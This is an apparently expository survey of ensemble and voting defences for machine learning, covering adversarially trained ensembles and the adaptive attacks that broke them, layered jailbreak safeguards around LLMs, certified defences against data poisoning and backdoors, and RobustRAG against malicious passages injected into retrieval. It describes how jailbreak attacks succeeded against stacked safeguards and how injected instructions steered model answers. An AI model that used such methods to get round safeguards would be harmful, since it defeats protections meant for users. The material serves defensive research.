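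Comparing two models' answers can also reveal some of their shared mistakes, even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' text answers, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses any mistake that both models make consistently, such as accepting that 61 is larger and rejecting that it is smaller.

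Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, because every extra version needed another team. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. The seventeen versions in Eckhardt and Lee's calculation are now affordable, but the calculation assumed seventeen separate draws from a wide pool of programmers. Seventeen programs from one language model come from a much narrower pool, and if most programs in that pool get a line of the specification wrong, the majority of the seventeen will too.

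## Ensembles trained to resist attack, and the attacks made for them

Seventeen programs generated by one language model may share a mistake by accident, but an attacker can cause shared mistakes deliberately by searching for an input that most of the voters get wrong. Several research groups have therefore trained ensembles in which an attack on one member should not work on the others. Many of these ensembles did well in their designers' tests but failed when other researchers attacked all the members together.

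### Why an attack on one model fools another

Separately trained networks start from different random weights and may have different architectures, yet an adversarial example made for one often fools the others. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on an explanation that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Photographs contain patterns that people use to recognise things, such as the shape of a cat's ears, and faint patterns that mean nothing to people but still correlate with the label. Ilyas and colleagues call the faint patterns *non-robust features*. Using them improves accuracy on new photographs from the same source, so networks learn them, but a very small change to the image can erase or replace them.

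Networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features. An attacker who replaces the faint patterns of a cat with those of a dog can therefore mislead all the networks. The shared training data causes a common-mode failure that the attacker can choose when to trigger.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, describe the weaknesses that models share as overlapping sets of directions. Only some directions of change around an image fool a given model, and a change that fools an ensemble has to lie where these directions overlap for several members. Estimating this overlap by comparing gradients takes little computation, because if two models' gradients point the same way, a change that raises one model's loss also raises the other's.

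### Attacking the whole ensemble

An attacker depends on transferability only when working from a substitute model rather than the ensemble itself. When an ensemble averages its members' scores, the averaging acts as one more layer, making the ensemble a single larger network whose gradient is the average of the members' gradients. An attacker with access to the ensemble can use this gradient to construct an attack, as with any other network.

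A rough calculation shows how much the differences between members can help. Suppose each member has a margin of m on some image, and a disturbance of ℓ2 size d in that member's worst direction reduces the margin by g · d. One member alone fails at a distance of m/g. Now suppose the gradients of M members are all perpendicular, so that the worst direction for one has no effect on the others. Their average has length g/√M, and the ensemble fails at

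d = √M · m/g

Three such members withstand a disturbance 1.73 times as large as one member can, and it takes 100 members to withstand one ten times as large. If the three decide by majority vote, the attacker only has to fool two, which takes a disturbance √2, or 1.41, times as large as fooling one. The calculation treats the gradients as constant, which is only reasonable for small disturbances. Still, it suggests that a few very fragile networks will make a fragile ensemble even if they differ as much as anyone could hope.

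A *randomised ensemble* answers each query with one member chosen at random, which takes less computation than running them all. Its chance of classifying an altered image correctly equals the share of members that do so. If an image fools one of two members, the attack succeeds half the time, and an attacker who can submit the image twice has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

Randomised ensembles are also easy to overrate. Testers usually deal with randomness by following the average gradient over many runs. If two members' gradients are equal and opposite, the average is zero and the attack makes no progress, even though following one member's gradient alone might have fooled that member. A fair test has to include attacks on individual members and on subsets of them.

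### Three ways to make members differ

*Adaptive diversity promoting*, or ADP, pushes apart the members' predictions for the wrong answers. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, left the top prediction alone because every member should give the right answer. They reasoned that an attack will transfer less easily if the members lean towards different wrong answers. Training minimises

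sum of the members' losses − α · H − β · log D

where α and β set the strength of the two added terms. H is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which rises as the probability spreads over more classes. D measures how different the members' lists of wrong-answer probabilities are. For two members D = 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the lists. Suppose both members give "cat" 70%. If one gives the other 30% to "dog" and the other gives it to "truck", D is 1. If both give it to "dog", D is 0.

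Pang and colleagues proved that the D term has no effect without the entropy term, because the best solution would then be for every member to assign 100% probability to the right answer. That would leave no wrong-answer probabilities for the D term to push apart.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's method pushes apart the gradients instead. Its *gradient alignment loss*, or GAL, is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇ₐ, ∇_b))

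where the sum runs over all pairs of members and ∇ₐ and ∇_b are the gradients of their losses with respect to the input. The formula is a smooth stand-in for the highest cosine among the pairs, and training adds λ times GAL to the average loss. The networks also need a nonlinear function that, unlike ReLU, never has a slope of zero. With ReLU, many entries of the gradients are zero and training stalls.

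Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL to defend against black-box attacks. Their attacker knew the architecture and the training data but not the weights, and trained five substitute networks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value (about 8/255), their strongest attack reduced an ordinary ensemble of five networks to 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble to 50.0%. On unaltered images, the GAL ensemble was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 84.0% compared with 88.9%. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.09, the GAL ensemble's accuracy fell to 11.7%.

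DVERGE works on the non-robust features themselves. Take a photograph of a dog and one of a ship. The training procedure searches for a slightly altered dog photograph that produces nearly the same activations in some layer of member A as the ship does. People still see a dog, but A tends to classify it as a ship, so the change must contain patterns that only A associates with ships. Member B then trains on the altered photograph with the label "dog". In general, member i minimises the average of

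Σ loss(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y)

where the sum runs over every other member j, x′ⱼ is the altered photograph made for j, and y is the label of the photograph before the change.

DVERGE trains each member of the ensemble on attacks made for the other members. Adversarial training uses attacks made for the network itself, which forces the network to rely less on non-robust features. DVERGE lets members keep such features as long as they use different ones, so the ensemble loses little accuracy on clean inputs. DVERGE takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

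Yang and colleagues compared the three methods in ensembles of three small networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every member classified correctly. Of the attacks that fooled one DVERGE member, only 3–6% also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP, and over 80% between two of the three GAL members. A measure of diversity can evidently improve during training without making attacks much less likely to transfer. ADP, for instance, compares the members' predictions on the training images, but an attack changes the image.

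The 3–6% figure covers only attacks made for one member at a time, so even a rate that low does not make an ensemble robust. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble looks for a change that works on several members at once. Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's robustness to such white-box attacks as still quite low. When they combined DVERGE with adversarial training, the ensemble had better clean accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better than with adversarial training alone, but it did worse against large white-box attacks. They say this is because a network of fixed size has less capacity for robust features if it also has to learn a varied set of non-robust ones.

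### Differing gradients need smooth models

A theorem in *TRS* (2021) explains why perpendicular gradients alone are not enough. It concerns an attack that tries to steer two models, F and G, to the same chosen wrong answer, and limits how often an attack made for F also works on G:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

The bound applies only when the disturbance is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The symbols have these meanings:

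- ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs.
- ℓ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the chosen wrong answer on an unaltered input. A high value means that both models firmly reject it.
- ε is the largest permitted disturbance in ℓ2, and B is the greatest length of either model's gradient.
- S is the highest cosine between the two gradients on any input. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
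- β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the input changes. A smooth model has a small β.

Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.2, with ℓ = 3, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 1. Then at most 27% of attacks transfer if the gradients point the same way, and at most 19% if they are perpendicular. With β = 5, the bound is above 1 even for perpendicular gradients, so it places no limit on how many attacks transfer.

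The diversity of an ensemble depends on regularising its members, because a gradient describes a model only very close to one input. If the gradients can change direction sharply, two models may have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that run side by side, so a small step crosses both. Smoothness makes the gradients informative about the whole region that an attack can reach.

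The TRS training method therefore adds two terms to the loss for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(∇_F, ∇_G)| + λ_b · max (‖∇_F‖ + ‖∇_G‖)

The first term is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. It uses the absolute value because, at a cosine of −1, whatever raises one model's loss lowers the other's, so the models would contradict each other. The second term penalises steep gradients. It takes the maximum over all inputs within a set distance of the training image, whereas an ordinary gradient penalty covers only the image itself.

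The table gives the accuracy of several ensembles on CIFAR-10 in the paper's white-box tests. Each size is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

| Training method | One-step attack, 0.02 | 50-step attack, 0.01 | 50-step attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
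| Perpendicular gradients and an ordinary gradient penalty | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Training for perpendicular gradients without smoothness gave no protection against the 50-step attacks. Adding an ordinary gradient penalty helped a little, and penalising the gradient at the steepest nearby point helped much more. A designer relying on the one-step results would have made the wrong choice, because TRS ranked below three methods there that it clearly beat under the stronger attacks.

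TRS kept only 15.1% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.02, less than two-thirds of the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). The single adversarially trained network tested by Athalye and colleagues kept 47% at 0.031. The networks and attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that making one network less sensitive protects better than making several sensitive networks different from each other.

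### What adaptive attacks did, from 2017 to 2020

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences combine to make a strong one. One defence they attacked combined a general classifier for handwritten digits with a set of specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. If the classifiers disagreed, the system could reject the image as a likely attack. To defeat it, they minimised the total loss of all the classifiers that could vote for their chosen wrong answer. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, and all of those classifiers agreed on the wrong answer. The changes to the images had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier but were still small.

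They also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 size of a successful attack rose only from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, and people still could not see the change. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases. The rate depended on which detector the attacker started with, and the detector that best resisted images made for one of the others was easier to evade with images made for a different one.

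For example, images made to evade either of the other two detectors also evaded the one by Feinman and colleagues more than 90% of the time, so that detector added little to the combination.

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 combined several models. One was ADP, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01. That figure was high because the original attacks stopped too early, after ten small steps, not because ADP's loss hides the gradient. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps instead of ten cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original, which cut it to 5%. Repeating that attack on the remaining images reduced accuracy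 to 0%.

Another ensemble gave each member a different yes-or-no task, such as telling one random half of the classes from the other, and chose the class that best matched their answers. Its designers reported 57% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly 40% when the limit was 0.5. The second result should have raised doubts, because an attacker who can shift every pixel value by half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square. The code applied several functions in a row that made the gradient numerically unstable, and once Tramèr and colleagues removed them, accuracy under attack fell below 5%.

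The remaining ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average as if it were one network. An attacker needs only two of the three votes, so the average is not quite the right target, but attacking it reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

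The defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble inside a single network. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and feeds them all to the network. Small classifiers attached to several layers each produce a list of scores. A rule called CrossMax then combines the lists:

1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that an overconfident layer cannot dominate.
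2. For each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer now gives that class, so that no class can dominate.
3. For each class, it takes the third-highest of the resulting scores as the final one, so that one or two misled layers cannot raise it on their own.

The defence was worth taking seriously. It needed no adversarial training, kept high clean accuracy and did well against AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench. When its designers started from a blank image and changed it until the network classified it as a cat, cat-like shapes appeared, as happens with many robust networks.

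Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and first looked for gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, where attacks that follow the gradient get stuck. Most of the spikes disappeared when the researchers held the random choices constant. They then retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

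CrossMax masked the gradient as well. A likely reason is that each final score depends on one layer at a time, and a small change to the image can switch it to another layer. Zhang and colleagues got around this by attacking a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then giving the resulting images to the real defence, relying on the attack to transfer. They also averaged the gradient over many runs to deal with the randomness. The table shows the accuracy after each addition to the attack, for changes of up to 8/255.

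| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 ordinary gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| the same, made on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The tests used 100 images from each dataset. Results varied by about 1 to 4 points between runs, which is far too little to affect the conclusion.

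An earlier version of the report overstated the damage because of a bug. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and tested them against the defence with a separate program, a check that guards against this kind of error.

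The corrected figures apply to the version without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher robustness for larger networks trained for longer and for versions with adversarial training, but they had not released those models or their training code, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them. Such versions may well keep more of their accuracy, but without a comparison it would be hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from the ensemble.

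### Ensemble defences of 2025 and 2026

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews later ensemble defences and finds that some add adversarial training, while others save time by training on faster, weaker attacks. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes LAFED, which uses each member's weaknesses to make the others' internal activations less alike.

In *E-SMAD* (November 2026), Naseem, Hu and colleagues describe one of the most recent ensembles trained to resist attack. They train three "student" networks to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher" network. To soften the teacher's preferences, they divide its scores by numbers called temperatures before computing the probabilities. Each student gets a different random assignment of temperatures to the wrong classes, so that the students learn different boundaries between classes.

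On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.1 (about three times the usual limit), a one-step attack fooled the ensemble on 34.9% of the images it had classified correctly. A ten-step attack fooled it on 40.5% when started from the original image and on 88.7% when started from a random point nearby. Both ten-step attacks fooled ADP and GAL on every image. For changes this large, the 34.9% and 40.5% results look impressive at first.

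However, the difference between the two ten-step attacks is a bad sign, because they had the same size limit and step size and differed only in where they started. The starting point should not matter this much unless the gradient at the original image is misleading or close to zero. High temperatures are a plausible cause, because earlier defences based on the same kind of training produced extreme scores that left attackers with almost no gradient. Naseem and colleagues do not report any attack adapted to this possibility.

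Their results also suggest that the ensemble contributed very little and that any protection came from each student's training. The average student on its own failed in 36.4%, 41.8% and 87.8% of cases under the three attacks, almost the same rates as the three students together.

Other recent work has similar gaps. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) reports that an ensemble helped simulated driving agents under attack, but it tested only a one-step attack, the kind that gave a wrong ranking of the ensembles in the TRS tests. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detection in vehicles, varies both the ensemble members' weights and the functions they compute. Either kind of variation alone gave weak protection against an attack on stop signs, but using both gave much more protection.

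*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an ensemble's members fail independently, the chance of an attack defeating their majority vote falls exponentially with the number of members. It gives similar bounds for failures with limited correlation. The independence assumption is the same one made in N-version programming, and it is even harder to defend when an attacker is looking for inputs on which the members fail together.

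### Safeguards stacked around a language model

Companies often surround a language model with several safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether the safeguards actually fail on different requests. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023:

- a filter for improbable text and another for unusual tokens
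- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies
- two probes that read the main model's activations, one from an early layer and one from a middle layer
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- a procedure that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote

They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, adapting the attack to that safeguard, and repeated each test three times. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the vote over altered copies reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

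Two safeguards might fail on the same requests because some requests are easier to push through. To account for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model and found an average correlation of 0.620 between the results of two runs. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and the uncertainty on each was too wide to distinguish it from the correlation between repeated runs. Pairs with the guard model had correlations close to zero, mainly because it blocked nearly everything, which left little variation to correlate.

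Most of the agreement arose because some requests succeeded more easily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee had described the same effect in programs, where separately built versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

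The filter for improbable text and the early probe blocked none of the 800 attack prompts given to every safeguard. Both passed on whatever the model replied, so their results had a correlation of 1. Such a correlation can be misread as a sign of a severe shared weakness.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of safeguards, more attacks succeeded than tests of each safeguard alone would predict. The prediction comes from counting the requests that got past every safeguard when each was attacked separately. For the six safeguards without the guard model, the predicted success rate was 47.3% and the actual rate was 57.3%, while 64.7% of attacks succeeded against the best of the six alone. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, the predicted rate was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%.

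Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation in the attack probably explains part of it. By the formula for joint failure, an attack that succeeds 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, succeeds in both of two runs on only about 67% of requests. The same prediction method would therefore make an unprotected model look safer than it is. Either way, testing each safeguard separately makes the stack look safer than it is.

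The original attack got past the guard model on 3% of requests, but a different kind of attack got past it on 19% with about a thirtieth of the search effort. This second attack did much worse than the original against the other six safeguards. A designer who tested only with the original attack would have overestimated the guard model, the one safeguard that made a large difference. The tests covered two small models from 2023 and single requests rather than conversations, so the percentages may not carry over to current commercial systems.

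Stacking also made the system refuse more harmless requests. Out of 100, the unprotected Vicuna refused 8. The seven safeguards, tested separately, refused 60 between them, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests.

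## Voting with a proven limit on an attacker's influence

Ensembles trained to resist attack usually failed because every member read the same altered input. Some defences instead divide the data so that one corrupted item can reach only a few voters. The designer assumes that the attacker controls all of those voters and checks whether the other votes still decide the result. If they do, the answer has a certificate, which is a proof that this amount of corruption cannot change it.

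The certificate depends only on the vote count and on how many voters the attacker can reach, so unlike the formulas for N-version programming, it does not assume that voters fail independently. Voters that share mistakes still make the ensemble less accurate.

### Counting the votes that poisoned records can change

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea against poisoned training data. Their method sorts the training records into groups, trains one model on each group and takes the models' most common answer. A fixed formula assigns each record to a group using only the record's own contents, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Inserting or deleting a record therefore changes only one group. Training also has to be exactly repeatable, with a fixed order of records and fixed random seeds, because otherwise an unchanged group could produce a different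 model.

Each inserted or deleted record can thus change at most one vote. Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The most harmful change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so r changes leave n₁ − r votes against n₂ + r. The winner stays ahead as long as

r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

If 50 models vote 32 to 11, with the other seven votes scattered, the limit is 10.5. Ten changed votes can narrow the result to 22 to 21, which leaves the answer the same, but eleven can overturn it. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may land in a different group and affect a second model. In this example, the certificate covers up to ten inserted records or five altered ones.

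The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Test set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
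| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models with about 20 images each can still vote well. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 leaves about 200 images for each, and the models disagree so much that the certificates shrink. The best CIFAR-10 result covers only nine of 50,000 training images.

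The defence works much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images and could withstand 392 changed labels on half of the test images. Most of the accuracy lost in the table therefore comes from training each model on too little data, not from voting.

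Training takes less computation than one might expect from the number of models, because each model trains only on its own share of the data. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Most of the extra computation comes after training, because every answer requires running all the models.

### Better certificates from the same votes

Levine and Feizi's count is pessimistic because it assumes that every corrupted record takes a vote from the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, made the count less pessimistic by using more models and letting each record reach several of them. Suppose there are 800 models and each record reaches 16 of them, the same share as one in 50. If ten of those 16 vote for the winner and six for the runner-up, corrupting the record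 can take only ten votes from the winner. The winner's lead shrinks by at most 20 votes, compared with 32 if all 16 had voted for the winner.

This method raised the share of test images with a correct, certified answer by up to 3.87 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 points on traffic signs. In this example, it would need 16 times as many models. Wang and colleagues report that the original method certifies over 46% of CIFAR-10 images against ten insertions or deletions and about 34% against twenty. Earlier defences that drew random samples of the training data certified less than 40% and 25% respectively, and their certificates had a small chance of being wrong.

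*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Partitioning comes close to this limit because N examples fill N/n groups of the necessary size, and an attacker has to corrupt up to half of them to change the vote. If the conjecture is true, large gains will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

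The same certificates cover many *backdoors*, hidden patterns that make a model give an answer the attacker chose. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that they apply only if the pattern wouldn't work without the attacker also poisoning the training data.

### Votes among fine-tuned language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be far too expensive, but *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, costs much less. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The copies voted on which tool an agent should call. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or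 0.5% of the data, to make the vote produce a different valid call. The winning tool was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

Running the 500 copies one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

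All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, and the certificate does not cover that model's training data. A backdoor planted in that data would be a common-mode failure.

Longer answers are harder to certify because changing one token changes the input for all later ones. In a test with 20 copies fine-tuned on human preferences between replies, a plain vote could guarantee on average about the first six tokens against one corrupted example, and at most half a token against nine. A run-off election, in which the copies first vote on all possible tokens and then choose between the top two, extended the guarantee to about eight tokens against one corrupted example and one token against nine.

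Ruling out one harmful answer is easier than proving that the answer will not change at all. Suppose 20 copies vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 12 votes for "Sorry", eight for "I" and none for "Sure". Changing three votes is enough to put "I" ahead, but a reply that begins with "I" may still be a refusal. Putting "Sure" ahead of both requires changing eight votes. Ghitu and Wicker's method computes a lower bound on the number of votes that must change for the harmful answer to win.

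The vote was also tested against a published attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. That much poisoned data far exceeded what the certificate covered and almost certainly reached every group. The vote still reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the case where a single model was most vulnerable. However, the attack was not designed to defeat a vote, so this result is much weaker evidence than a certificate.

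### Answering from each document separately

Many systems answer questions using *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which retrieves passages of text, for example through a web search, and gives them to a language model along with the question. If all the passages go into one prompt, a single false passage can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which malicious instructions in one passage made two models give the attacker's answer to between 66% and 100% of questions.

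The RobustRAG defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. An attacker who injects one passage into the top ten also pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, so the certificate is calculated from the votes of the other nine. The injected passage can add only one vote to the runner-up, so the answer stands if the winner leads by at least two votes among those nine.

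Written answers cannot be counted this way, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards keywords with counts below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. One injected passage can change whether a keyword is kept only if its count is close to the threshold. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues generate a final answer for every combination of these borderline keywords and check that every answer is right.

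For longer texts, RobustRAG instead adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one malicious passage cannot overturn a lead of more than 1.

When one passage in ten was malicious, RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short written answers. Its accuracy without an attack was usually close to that of ordinary RAG. In one test with a certified accuracy of 38%, it answered 72% of questions correctly under two actual attacks. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between these two figures. Each dataset contained only 100 questions, so the percentages are uncertain by several points.

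RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, much less than ten times, because each run processes only one passage. But with the passages separated, no single run can answer a question about where a film's director was born if one passage names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are malicious. Newer defences try to cope with more corruption or to lose less accuracy:

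- *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents according to their search rank or another measure of reliability, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored search rank because attackers can manipulate it.
- *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the defence to the retrieval stage, before the passages reach the language model.
- *PRA-RAG* (2026) represents combinations of passages as points in space and looks for a centre that covers the majority of them. With 20% of passages poisoned, it was right on 68% of questions in one test, and the attack succeeded on 1%. It did better than RobustRAG, but these are results under particular attacks. Its certificate limits how far the combined meaning can shift and does not guarantee the right answer.

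### Covering an image with masks

In a *patch attack*, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Lipschitz certificates give little protection here because the change is too large. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead covers parts of the image with 36 overlapping masks, one at a time. At least one mask hides the entire patch, wherever it is.

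A majority vote over the masked images would not be safe, because most of the masks leave the patch visible and the wrong answer could win 35 to 1. PatchCleanser therefore tests the dissenting answers:

1. It classifies all 36 masked images. If the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked image whose label is in the minority and applies all 36 masks again on top of the first. If every result matches the minority label, it returns that label.
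3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to give the right answer under every pair of masks, which the designer can check on a clean test image. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask in the first round hides it and the classifier gives the right label, so the first-round labels cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and the classifier will then give the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes, because once a first mask has hidden the patch, the classifier gives the right answer under every second mask.

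On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a point below that of the same classifier without a defence. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds to classify an image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%.

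The designer has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the certificate does not cover larger patches. When Xiang and colleagues allowed a patch twice as wide, certified accuracy fell to 46.1%. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was also lower against two patches that each covered 1% of the image (45.8%) than against one that covered 2% (63.2%).

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy in the same setting with a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them hide any patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule recovers the right label. An attacker who controls the labels on the images where the patch is still visible could try to give a wrong label exactly six votes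 as well. The 75.5% is therefore not yet comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

PatchCleanser certifies clean test images with known labels, but a system in use does not know whether an incoming image already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that applying the same check to incoming images fails when a patch has changed the classifier's answer on an image that had a certificate. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which contradicts the classifier's answer for the unmasked image, so the patched image cannot pass the check.

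MRCert uses up to four masks at once and applies different tests to images that appear clean and images that appear to contain one patch. It certified the right answer for 35.1% of ImageNet images containing a patch 16 pixels wide, while the best earlier method certified none. The guarantee assumes that each image contains at most one patch.

### Voting over noisy copies

An attacker can also change every pixel slightly, and then no mask helps. Randomised smoothing instead takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The attacker's change affects every copy, but the noise limits how many votes that change can shift.

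Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the image. Let p_A be the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change if the ℓ2 size of the attacker's change is less than

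R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

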